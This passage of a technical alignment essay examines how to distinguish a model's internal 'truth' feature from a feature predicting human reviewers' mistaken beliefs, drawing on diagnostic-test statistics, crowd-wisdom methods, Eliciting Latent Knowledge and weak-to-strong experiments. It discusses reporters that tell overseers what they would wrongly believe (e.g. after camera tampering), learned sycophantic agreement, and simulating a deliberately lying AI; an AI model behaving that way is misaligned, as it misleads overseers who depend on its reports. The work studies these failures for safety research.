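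The formulas in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* can correct for a reference's errors when its error rates are known and, among patients with the same true state, each test's errors are independent of the reference's. Suppose a researcher somehow knows that the reviewers catch 90% of flaws and never reject sound code. Their 450 rejections then imply 500 flawed snippets. Both features flag all 450 rejected snippets, so under independence each must detect every flaw. The truth feature flags 500 snippets, so its corrected specificity is 100%. The belief feature flags only 450, which is 50 fewer than the number of flaws it would have to detect. The formula therefore gives it −50 false alarms on 500 sound snippets, or a specificity of 110%. Specificity cannot exceed 100%, so the belief feature's errors cannot be independent of the reviewers' errors.

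This exposes the belief feature without a correct label on any disputed snippet. However, it depends on the 90% figure, which must account for flaws that nobody has found. Some bad features would also pass. For example, a feature that flags the 450 rejected snippets and 50 sound ones gets the same corrected scores as the truth feature, although it is wrong on 100 snippets.

### Two tests in two populations

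Hui and Walter found a way to estimate the error rates of both tests when neither is a perfect reference. Let $\theta_g$ be the share of people in population $g$ who have the disease. Test 1 gives a false alarm for a share $\alpha_1$ of healthy people and misses a share $\beta_1$ of ill people, and $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_2$ are the same rates for test 2. If the tests err independently given the true state, the share of people who test positive on both is

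$$P_g(+,+) = \theta_g(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2) + (1-\theta_g)\,\alpha_1\alpha_2.$$

The first term counts ill people who test positive on both tests, and the second counts healthy people who do. Similar equations hold for the other three combinations of results. The shares of the four combinations add up to one, so a single population provides only three independent frequencies, too few to find five unknowns. If the tests' error rates stay the same, a second population adds three more frequencies but only one unknown, its own share of ill people. The resulting six equations in six unknowns have a solution if the disease is more common in one population than in the other.

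Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

| Population | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

From these eight counts they estimated that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium had tuberculosis. They also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In the sanatorium study, both tests had also been given to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by culture. Among those patients, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates.

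The equations always have a second solution, in which the ill and the healthy are swapped and each test's error rates become its success rates. The counts can't rule this out, so the researcher has to know from another source that at least one test is better than guessing. CCS also leaves uncertain which end of a probe means "true".

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their example uses two skin tests, both of which could miss a patient whose skin doesn't react. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) calls the assumption unrealistic in many practical situations. The paper allows for dependence by adding one covariance between the tests' results among ill people and another among healthy people. This adds two unknowns, but Hui and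 Walter's method already needs all six of its equations to solve for the existing ones.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) uses the method to estimate the error rates of machine-learning classifiers, so a researcher could also try it on features. The two tests would be the reviewers' verdicts and a feature, and the two populations would be two collections of code with different shares of flawed snippets. Suppose the reviewers miss 10% of the flaws in both collections. If the researcher pairs their verdicts with the truth feature, the method correctly estimates that the feature is perfect and that the reviewers miss 10%. If the researcher pairs them with the belief feature, which always agrees with the reviewers, the method estimates that both are perfect. The two results contradict each other about the reviewers, but the frequencies don't show which pair errs independently.

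### Several annotators with one misconception

With more people to compare, one collection of code is enough. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with errors in patients' records. Its model estimates how often each observer is wrong, even when the true answer is unavailable. The same model can be used for diagnostic tests, according to the documentation of Stan, a program for statistical modeling. Walter and Irwig point out that assuming the most senior observer is always right, though simpler, biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

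A computer can fit the model by starting from the majority verdict on each item and counting how often each observer departs from it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Three observers who give yes/no verdicts produce seven free frequencies, which equals the number of unknowns: two error rates for each observer and the share of items whose answer is yes. The model assumes, as Hui and Walter do, that observers err independently given the true answer.

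A shared misconception breaks this assumption. Suppose three reviewers judge 1,000 snippets, 500 sound and 500 flawed. In 50 of the flawed snippets, the flaw is a timing error that looks like sound code to all three. Each reviewer also accidentally reverses their verdict on a random 10% of snippets. The next table shows the results the Dawid–Skene model would give, using expected numbers.

| Verdicts | Snippets | Flawed, according to the model | Actually flawed |
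|---|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 401 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Two pass, one rejects | 146 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| One passes, two reject | 124 | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| All three reject | 329 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The model estimates that 55% of the snippets are sound and that every reviewer errs 10% of the time. This fits the frequencies exactly, because the reviewers' slips are independent once we know whether a snippet *looks* sound. The snippets the model labels as sound are therefore the ones that look sound to reviewers. Adding more reviewers with the same misconception would make the model more confident in these labels. If the researcher adds the two features as extra observers, the model attributes no errors to the belief feature and 50 errors to the truth feature.

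Replacing one of the three with a specialist who recognizes timing errors doesn't help. The model still converges on what the other two see, and it estimates the specialist's false-alarm rate at 17% when the true rate is 10%. The result changes with two specialists and two ordinary reviewers. Of the 550 snippets that look sound to an ordinary reviewer, both specialists reject about 45, whereas they would both reject only about 16 if their errors were independent and occurred at the same rates. No set of independent error rates fits these verdicts, and four reviewers provide enough frequencies to reveal the poor fit.

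The researcher then knows that the two kinds of reviewer consistently disagree about a group of snippets. The verdicts can't show which kind is right, since the specialists might share a mistaken belief about timing. But the disagreement gives the researcher a reason to recheck a few dozen snippets that a panel with the same training would have passed.

### Keeping what is stable across settings

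Another approach compares settings instead of people. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, observed that misleading cues often vary in strength from place to place. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable. A learner that mixes the photographs together loses this information. Their method keeps the settings separate and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in each:

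$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e.$$

Here $\Phi$ turns an input into features, $w$ is a classifier on those features, and $R^e$ is the average error in setting $e$. The condition requires the same $w$ to be the best possible classifier in each setting. For a yes/no feature, this means that the probability of each label given the feature's value must be the same in every setting.

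Arjovsky and colleagues tested a practical approximation on colored images of handwritten digits. The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but the researchers reversed a random quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape could predict only 75% of them. The color matched the label on 80% of the images in one training setting, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A network trained the ordinary way relied on color and classified only 17.1% of the test images correctly. The invariant method reached 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% of a network that saw the images without color.

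Now suppose the two settings are two teams of reviewers, one that misses 50 of the 500 flaws and another that misses 200. The belief feature depends on which team is judging and predicts that team's verdicts exactly.

| | Team that misses 50 | Team that misses 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth feature's agreement with the labels | 95% | 80% |
| Belief feature's agreement with the labels | 100% | 100% |
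| Snippets passed when the truth feature indicates a flaw | 10% | 40% |
| Snippets passed when the belief feature indicates a flaw | 0% | 0% |

The truth feature's relation to the label varies between settings, as the color's did, so the method discards it and keeps the belief feature. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that the practical version of the method performs better the more the misleading cue's relation to the label varies. A greater difference between the teams would therefore make the method favor the belief feature more clearly, which is the wrong choice here.

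This result holds only if the belief feature adjusts to the team. Suppose instead that it always predicts the stricter team's labels, and that the other team misses the same 50 flaws and 150 more. The belief feature would match 100% of the stricter team's labels and 85% of the other team's. Neither it nor the truth feature is stable across teams, so invariance gives no reason to prefer either, but the belief feature still fits the combined labels better.

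Using different programming languages as the settings, with the same reviewers throughout, doesn't solve the problem either. In the dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, a student argues that image classification amounts to predicting human annotations, and that the way people annotate is often stable across settings. A stable annotation process leads to the right answer when people label images of cows, but when reviewers judge code, the stable process includes their blind spots, and the belief feature is a model of that process.

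### When a minority knows the answer

The methods above use only people's verdicts. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) also ask people to predict how others will vote, then select the answer that gets more votes than predicted. This answer, which they call *surprisingly popular*, can differ from the majority's.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who vote yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who vote no typically know about Harrisburg and expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes, but fewer people vote yes than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

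Prelec and colleagues explain the method with a simplified case in which 60% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. Everybody knows both figures but not which case is real. If they first consider the two cases equally likely, someone inclined to vote yes should think Philadelphia is the capital with probability $0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6$, and so predict $0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 78\%$ yes votes. Someone inclined to vote no should give it a probability of 0.2 and predict 66%. The average prediction is 73%, well above the actual 60%. Any prediction that mixes the two cases lies between 60% and 90%, so the true answer always gets more votes than predicted.

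Weighting labelers' votes by their confidence does not guarantee the correct answer. Two questions can have the same votes and the same confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can always be right.

They tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged from photographs, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. People mostly predicted nearly even votes on the general knowledge items, which gave the method few chances to overrule a majority. The art prices show that the method can also help with experts. Professionals were so reluctant to call a work expensive that their majority was right about a $100,000 work only 10% of the time. The method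 in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter.

The same could happen with code. Suppose four of 20 reviewers notice a timing error and predict that 15% of the panel will reject the snippet, while the other 16 predict 5%. The average prediction is 7%, but 20% reject the snippet, so "flawed" is surprisingly popular. The method can correct some labels on disputed snippets this way and lower $q$, the share of those labels that match the belief feature. But if no reviewer notices the error, nobody rejects the snippet, and any prediction above zero makes "sound" surprisingly popular. MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* also stresses that the method relies on a well-informed subgroup.

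The method can also fail when only a few people are mistaken. If the four reviewers objected to sound code because of a superstition their colleagues had never heard of, the numbers would be the same. The proof excludes this case by assuming ideal respondents, who know how many people would vote each way in each case. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that real respondents will fall short of this ideal.

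Replacing people's predictions with the belief feature might save effort, but the more accurate the feature is, the less it can contribute to this method. The method works because people are unsure which answer is correct, which pulls their predictions away from the actual vote. A model that knew the capital was Harrisburg and predicted the vote accurately would predict 60%, so no answer would be surprisingly popular.

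### Telling the model who is judging

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training example, so that the model can learn how feedback depends on who gives it. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any the model has seen and ask for an answer that would satisfy that evaluator. This method tries to extrapolate from the differences between evaluators, which invariant risk minimization discards.

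Their first experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and political writing with a progressive or conservative slant. Each training example included a description of its slant, and the final prompt asked for an unbiased perspective, which had not appeared in training. An automatic grader rated the model's treatment of opposing views as even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training on the same texts without descriptions and 49.4% after training with shuffled descriptions, so the content of the descriptions mattered. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, though it refused more often. The descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted texts. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote those texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the results as indicating only the direction of the effect.

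The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B to check a user's answers to one-digit additions. When the user's answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing. The prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility", a percentage that rose with $s$. During training $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and in the test the prompt described an evaluator with $s = 0$. The model agreed with 21.6% of incorrect answers, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. These are averages over nine runs that differed only in random seed. In six runs the model learned to respond strongly to the description, and in the other three it never overcame the original model's tendency to agree.

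The results are encouraging, but neither experiment required the model to go beyond what its evaluators knew. Unslanted writing lies between the progressive and the conservative examples. In the arithmetic task, disagreeing with a wrong answer already earned a higher reward than agreeing whenever $s$ was below 1, which was half of the training range. The researchers also had the correct sums, so the rewards under a less suggestible evaluator trained the model to give the right answer.

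For code, the training labels might come from two teams, one with an hour for each snippet and one with a day. The final prompt would describe a reviewer who never misses a flaw. In the truth-first arrangement, this reviewer can always see what settles the question, so $v(x) = 1$ on every snippet and the belief feature equals the truth feature. The model's prediction of the reviewer's verdict would then be its own best estimate of the truth.

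But no real team has $v(x) = 1$ on every snippet. Both teams would pass the 15 snippets whose flaws are of undiscovered kinds. A model could therefore fit every label from both teams and still predict, as the thorough-reviewer feature does, that the "perfect" reviewer will pass all 15. We can't tell from the labels whether the model has learned this pattern or the intended one. A third team with a week for each snippet would not help if it missed the same flaws.

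Harris and colleagues argue that it is easier to describe feedback accurately than to give accurate feedback. This is partly true of reviewers, because a researcher can record how long reviewers spent but not how many flaws they missed. Harris and colleagues also consider whether a model might use a description to infer which real evaluator is judging, and so give little weight to an ideal evaluator that doesn't exist. They expect a model to take such a description at face value to some extent, but they are uncertain and say the problem deserves more attention.

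## Whether training favours the simpler feature

When two features fit every label equally well, which one training returns depends on the learning method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to return some predictors more readily than others that fit the data just as well. Neural networks tend towards simple predictors. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which networks fitted simpler functions earlier in training. If the truth feature is simpler, training might therefore return it even if no disputed snippet has a correct label.

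A researcher can strengthen the tendency with a *regularizer*, a penalty that training adds to the error:

$$\text{total} = \text{error} + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}.$$

If both features make the same number of errors, training favours the one with the smaller penalty for any positive $\lambda$. The researcher therefore needs a penalty that is reliably smaller for the truth feature.

### The translator and the simulator

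Much of the argument about which feature is simpler goes back to the report on the diamond in the vault. Christiano and colleagues imagine a *predictor*, a model that forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and attach a reporter that answers questions about what is really happening. They assume the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The two nets can contain different variables. The predictor's might describe what is at every point in space, while a person's might describe whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad.

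One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the person's variable accordingly. The other, the *human simulator*, takes only the predicted video and the system's actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them. Christiano's 2021 post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* writes an idealized person's answer to a question $q$ as

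$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\, P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big),$$

where $\omega$ is what the person observes, $s$ is a possible course of events, and $O(s)$ is what that course of events would look like. The person considers every course of events that fits the video, weighs each by its probability, and answers from the result. If somebody has skilfully tampered with the camera, the most probable explanation of the video is that the diamond is safe, and the human simulator reports that it is. In the terms used so far, the direct translator reads out the truth feature and the human simulator the belief feature.

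There are two arguments that the truth feature is simpler than the belief feature. In the truth-first arrangement, the belief feature is $v\,t + (1-v)\,m$, so computing it requires everything needed to compute $t$, plus a model of what reviewers see and how they go wrong. Christiano and colleagues argue, without assuming this arrangement, that the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning to answer even one question, while the direct translator needs only the concepts that the question mentions. Training a separate reporter for a single question should therefore increase the translator's advantage.

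### When the model already predicts people

Both arguments measure how complex a feature is to build from scratch. But a language model is trained to predict what people write, so it may already contain the model of human reasoning. A summary in the discussion of *a problem and three ideas*, another of Christiano's 2021 posts, gives this as the reason to worry, since for a system that already predicts people, saying what they would say may be simpler than learning to translate its own knowledge. Christiano and colleagues consider this kind of reuse almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. But they concentrate on a simulator that models people without reusing the predictor, because a method that only prevents reuse would not rule out that simulator.

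If the model has already computed both features, a probe only has to read one of them. A linear probe uses the same number of weights for either direction, but the weights can differ in size. Suppose that a probe's output has to differ by 8 between "true" and "false", and that the activations differ by 4 along the belief direction and by 2 along the truth direction. The probe then needs a weight of 2 to read belief and a weight of 4 to read truth. Under a penalty on squared weights, which Christiano and colleagues use as their example of a complexity penalty, the penalty is 4 for belief and 16 for truth. The outcome here depends on how strongly each feature stands out in the activations, and there is good reason to expect human opinion to stand out in a model trained on human writing.

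The truth feature may also be harder to read because the model's concepts differ from ours. Christiano and colleagues work through a case based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to three fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain the counts with a short list of objects, such as one of 13 cells that moves along a row or column at speed 2. To report whether such an object is at a given place, the direct translator needs the object's exact pattern of cells, while the human simulator needs only the rule for how it behaves. For larger objects, the description of the pattern would grow in proportion to the number of cells and the description of the behaviour would grow more slowly, so beyond some size the simulator would be the simpler reporter. It may also be faster,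 because the translator has to check every cell.

This case is deliberately artificial. For code, the gap between the model's concepts and ours is probably smaller, because a language model learned about bugs from people who were describing them. But a model that had learned to recognize faulty code from patterns nobody has named would need a longer translation into our concepts. Translation should be hardest for systems such as Go-playing networks, whose knowledge has never been connected to sentences.

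### Penalties and their counterexamples

The Game of Life case is Christiano and colleagues' counterexample to penalizing complexity. The human simulator's size depends only on how people think, whereas the translator can keep growing as the predictor becomes more detailed. But if people label with the help of AI assistants that improve along with the predictor, a simulator of those people has to grow too.

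A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The human simulator has to infer causes from the video, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. But if the inference is easy, the simulator does a fixed amount of work for each question, and the translator is slower when the predictor is large enough. Very hard problems don't necessarily help either, because neither reporter could decrypt an encrypted message, for example. The researcher needs questions that take a person a lot of inference but that the predictor has already solved. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a dataset of such questions exists, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

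"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. If a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen and the screen later tears, the predictor computes that the theft happened before it computes whether a person will notice. The translator can then answer, while the simulator needs the rest of the video. Some evidence fits this idea, since the quirky models' middle layers tracked the correct answer more reliably than their later ones. But the order can be reversed. If a robber first tampers with the camera so that nobody could detect a theft, and only then decides whether to steal, what people will believe is settled before the truth is. A reporter that answers "safe" once the predictor has computed that the diamond will either be safe or look safe would then answer before the translator.

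The next proposal penalizes reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. It might check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce nonsense in any other predictor. A human simulator works with every predictor that represents the video in the same way. However, a simulator can escape the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to another. This needs little extra information if the predictor has a short description, as a physics simulation might even when it contains a vast number of atoms.

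In 2021, Christiano also proposed a way to offset the complexity that the translation adds. Suppose that a description of how people think takes 1,000 bits and the translation takes 300. Training would choose the translation first, then accept only models of human thinking that agree with it on the training questions. In the best case, only one in $2^{300}$ models meets this condition, so 700 more bits are enough to pick out the right one. The total is 1,000 bits, the same as for the human model alone. This removes the translator's disadvantage but gives it no advantage, and Christiano hoped that a second, more careful set of labels would provide one. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of joint work with him, identifies many problems with the proposal and fixes some of them.

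*ELK prize results* describes further attempts from a competition run by the Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report. One strategy is to train a reporter that is useless for predicting what people will believe. This would heavily penalize the human simulator, but it would also penalize the truth feature, which in the code example supplies about three quarters of the information needed to predict the reviewers' verdicts. Other proposals fail against a simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers then depend on the predictor's state without reporting what that state represents.

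These counterexamples show that a penalty can fail, but they don't show that it would fail on a given language model. The complexity penalty, for instance, fails only if translation is more complicated than human thinking, and somebody could in principle measure whether that is true of the model.

### Christiano and Burns on how simply truth is stored

Christiano addressed this point in his reply to Burns's plan for listing truth-like features. Burns had argued that capable models would represent truth even on questions that no human can answer. Suppose a model's input is a series of such questions, each followed by its correct answer. If the model can answer the next question, it should continue with a correct answer, and representing that the text so far has been true helps it do so. Burns expected future models to store this information in a form that a simple probe can read, much as current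 models store the sentiment of a text.

Christiano accepted the first step and, on a suitable reading of "represent", the second. But he thought the argument left open how hard the representation would be to read. Instead of reporting the truth, a reporter could use everything the model knows to give whichever answer lowers the training error, including by predicting the labeler. He took the core empirical hypothesis to be that reporting the truth is simpler, and gave it better than even odds, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns put his confidence at 75–80%, mostly because he expected developers could adjust the prompt or the training if a model did not initially store truth in a simple form.

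On this view, whether a method uses labels matters less than it seems. If truth is stored as a single direction, honest answers are much simpler than nearly every way of cheating, and a supervised probe with a complexity penalty should find them too. Both CCS and the supervised probe are likely to fail if truth is stored in a complicated way. Christiano would add whatever labels were available, but he would suspect overfitting if a method needed them. Burns partly disagreed, and hoped to combine enough properties of truth to identify it without relying on simplicity alone.

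The hypothesis is hard to test with questions that people can answer. Christiano pointed out that we should expect a model to store something very close to its next output in a clean form, so a simple feature that does about as well as the output is weak evidence that truth is simple. The odds he and Burns gave in 2022 were personal judgements about models that did not yet exist.

### Mistakes that follow a rule

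The penalties determine which feature training favours when both fit the labels equally well. Reviewers' mistakes can make the human-belief feature fit better, and a preference for the truth feature then has to outweigh that advantage. The size of the advantage depends largely on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

A network could only memorize random human mistakes one by one, so they give a belief feature no advantage. But if the 50 missed flaws are all timing errors, the network could learn a single rule that covers them.

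We can compare the two features by the number of bits it takes to describe all the labels. The truth feature needs a list of exceptions, and saying which 50 of the 500 flawed snippets the reviewers passed takes

$$\log_2 \binom{500}{50} \approx 230 \text{ bits}.$$

The belief feature needs no list, but it does need a description of the reviewers' blind spots. Suppose this adds 1,000 bits.

| Labels | Missed flaws | Extra bits for the truth feature | Extra bits for the belief feature | Shorter description |
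|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 230 | 1,000 | truth |
| 10,000 | 500 | 2,340 | 1,000 | belief |

Beyond about 4,300 labels, the belief feature takes fewer bits than the truth feature. More data of the same quality therefore favours the wrong feature, while better data raises that threshold. If reviewers missed one flaw in every 10,000 labels instead of one in every 20, the truth feature would keep its advantage past 700,000 labels. But if pretraining has already supplied the description of the blind spots and pointing to it takes only 10 bits, three missed flaws among 30 flawed snippets are enough to favour the belief feature. Real training doesn't minimize this number of bits, so the figures show only the direction of the trade-off.

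Christiano and colleagues expect that a training method that favours the honest reporter on perfect data should still do so when the data contain a few errors of this kind. They suggest finding the labels that most affect the reporter's answers on disputed inputs, then rechecking or discarding them. This should work well when a handful of labels determines which reporter is learned. Fifty timing errors would share their influence, so removing any one of them might change very little. A learner that needs fewer labels would also help, since people could check each one more carefully. But an easy way to learn from fewer labels is to let the reporter share the predictor's computations, which might lead it to reuse the predictor's model of people.

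Some mistakes come from requiring more than a correct answer. The discussion of Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* notes that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that predicting a person's wording takes a fairly good understanding of how they think. Training a system to match the wording therefore encourages it to model people, even if it reports the truth. Christiano's remedy is to compare pairs of answers and penalize one only when it is unambiguously worse than the other, so that an honest answer isn't penalized for unusual wording. This doesn't help with the missed flaws, because reviewers who overlook a flaw are sure that "sound" is the better answer.

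### Strong students and weak teachers

*Weak-to-strong generalization* is an experimental version of this problem. Researchers train a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker model, the teacher, which stands in for the human reviewer. They then test the student against the correct answers. If the student copies the teacher's mistakes, it behaves as if it had learned a belief feature for the teacher, whereas correcting them means it has recovered something closer to the truth.

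Burns and other researchers published the best-known experiments in 2023. According to Harris and colleagues, the students corrected some, but not all, of their teachers' errors without seeing any correct answers. The researchers also found that first training the student on unlabelled material related to the task reliably helped it recover the correct answers from the teacher's labels. Harris and colleagues take this as support for the idea that a student does not learn its teacher's errors when the intended concept already stands out clearly enough to be the simpler fit.

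A student can be more accurate than its teacher without having learned the underlying rule. If a teacher is wrong on a random 10% of questions, a student that learns the rule will be more accurate than the teacher, but so will a student that perfectly predicts the teacher's most likely answer. Only errors that the student could have predicted show whether it has learned the rule or the teacher's answers. The same distinction appears in the theorem by Friedl and colleagues about learnable mistakes (2026), which shows that an agent that earns the highest possible reward copies the mistakes it can predict. Harris and colleagues also expect systematic errors to persist, because some undesirable habits, such as agreeing with the user, are simple and remove a large part of the training error, which makes them easy to learn.

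These experiments may also give better results than human labels would. A student has usually read very little text by its teacher, so it has to learn the teacher's blind spots from the labels alone, whereas a language model has read a great deal about what people get wrong. In the calculation above, the student is nearer to the 1,000-bit case and the language model may be nearer to the 10-bit case.

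In Harris and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the models trained without a description of the evaluator would have earned about the same reward by always agreeing with the user as by always answering correctly. They had no information about $s$, the reward for agreeing with a wrong sum. If $s$ was spread evenly over its training range, it averaged 1, the same as the reward for correcting the user. On correct sums, honest answers and constant agreement earned the same. Over training, these models' rate of false agreement went from 47.4% to 47.9%, and their accuracy went from 52.6% to 51.5%.

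These models kept the behaviour they started with. The tie did not make them honest, even though they only had to add one-digit numbers, and the experiment gives no sign that simplicity influenced them either way. This is a single result from one small model, and training also included a bonus for varied outputs. Still, it suggests that the habits a model has before training can decide a tie.

### A bet on the model

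Real training favours some capable agents over others, although Friedl and colleagues' theorem about flawless feedback assumes it doesn't. Training starts from a particular model and responds to features that stand out, so a method might nearly always return the truth feature, or nearly always the belief feature. The theorem can't help estimate the odds, because it assumes shared variables and so leaves out how hard translation is.

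Relying on simplicity to pick out the truth feature therefore seems likely to work for a model that stores truth as a clear direction and has careful labelers whose remaining mistakes are hard to predict. It seems unlikely to work for a model that knows its labelers' blind spots well and has learned about the subject in terms that people don't use. The second description fits a very capable model better, which is unfortunate because people would most need to read out the knowledge of such a model.

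Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to protect the vault at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and different data, so that they didn't depend on a single penalty. They would treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter described tampering. A reporter that fits the training data and then disagrees with the rest is probably reporting something a person would have missed. For code, a snippet would pass only if every reporter passed it. One reporter that reads the truth feature would then be enough to catch a hidden flaw, but a false alarm from any reporter would also block a sound snippet. This reasoning fails if researchers train the reporters to disagree for its own sake, as diversification does, because a warning might then mean only that one reporter had to differ. The reporters would also all read the same model, so if human opinion stands out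 much more strongly in it than truth does, they may all fail together.

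## Telling the features apart by confidence and consistency

A selection rule that uses no human labels can't inherit their mistakes. Burns suggested such a rule for the case where a search has found both the truth feature and the belief feature, and the researcher only needs to tell which is which. On questions that only a very capable model can answer, he expected the belief feature to give roughly even odds, because people don't know the answer, and the truth feature to be confident. The researcher would keep the more confident feature. A second rule is to keep the feature whose answers are more consistent with one another, since true statements never contradict each other and people's beliefs often do.

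### Confidence on questions that people cannot answer

The confidence test needs probabilities instead of yes/no answers, so each feature now gives the probability that a snippet is sound. The code example also gains two collections of 100 snippets. The first is raw machine code, the numbers that a processor executes, which the model can follow but the reviewers can't. The second is code whose soundness depends on a setting on a customer's computer that neither the reviewers nor the model has seen.

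| Snippets | Truth feature | Belief feature | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in machine code | near 0 or near 1 | near 0.5 | truth feature |
| 50 missed flaws | near 0 | near 1 | neither |
| 100 with an unseen setting | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | neither |

The test identifies the truth feature only on the machine code. On the missed flaws, both features give confident answers that contradict each other. In the truth-first formula, $v = 0$ in both cases, because reviewers cannot see what settles the question. The cases differ in $m$, the answer reviewers give without seeing it, which is 0.5 for machine code and 1 for a missed flaw. So the test needs inputs on which people fail and know that they are failing.

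When a reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, Burns replied that the researcher can choose the questions. This is a good reply, because the researcher has to tell the features apart only once. If the researcher can use machine code to identify which feature is the model's own view, they can then use that feature on ordinary code to catch the 50 missed flaws, without anyone having to find one first. People only have to recognize that they can't read machine code, which is much easier than reviewing code without mistakes.

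This method assumes that a probe reads the same feature in source code and in machine code. A probe trained on ordinary source code might read the truth feature there but a different feature in machine code, and no label on the machine code would reveal the change.

The thorough-reviewer feature is a bigger problem. A reviewer who tries every known technique would run the machine code through a disassembler, a program that turns it back into readable instructions, and reach a confident verdict. A feature that predicts this reviewer's verdict therefore passes the test. To get 50/50 from this feature, the researcher needs questions that no careful person could answer by any known method, and the model is more likely to be unsure about those too.

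Burns also considered a rival feature that would be confident on every question, a prediction of what a misaligned AI system would say. He sketched a separate test for it. A system that lies deliberately has to keep track of its lies, so the questions on which the two features disagree should be easier to predict from the simulation of the liar than from the model's own view. This test doesn't apply to reviewers, because someone who overlooks a flaw doesn't keep track of the mistake, and a simulation of that person needs no internal record of it.

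Confidence is also hard to compare between features because it depends on the scale of the probe's weights. A linear probe turns a score $z$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a score of 0.4 becomes 0.60. Multiplying the probe's weights by five raises the score to 2 and the probability to 0.88, but leaves every yes/no answer the same. The researcher therefore has to fix the scale first, for example by matching each feature's probabilities to its accuracy on ordinary code. Contrast-consistent search adds to the problem because its confidence term pushes the probe away from 0.5 on every training question, including those that nobody can answer.

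### Confidence where there is nothing to know

In an experiment that bears on this test, Canavan and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems with political claims that are not objectively true or false, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good truth probe would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the political claims. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model than the one in their other main tests.

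Let $G$ be a method's scores on the maths and $P$ its scores on the politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. The researchers measured

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14 (\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

The result is close to 1 if the political scores cluster tightly around the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Multiplying a probe's weights by five changes the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the result doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

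Some methods scored above 0.8 at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, where guessing scores 0.5. But every method that used no labels, or only labels on easy questions, had a relative confidence below 60%. If the averages were equal, 60% would mean that the variance on political claims was two thirds of the variance on maths solutions. Relative confidence can also be low because of the last term in the fraction, when a method gives one kind of statement high scores and the other low scores. Contrast-consistent search failed in this way, sorting the statements by the dataset they came from. A probe trained on full labels, with a target of 0.5 for political claims, did well, so the activations did contain the necessary information.

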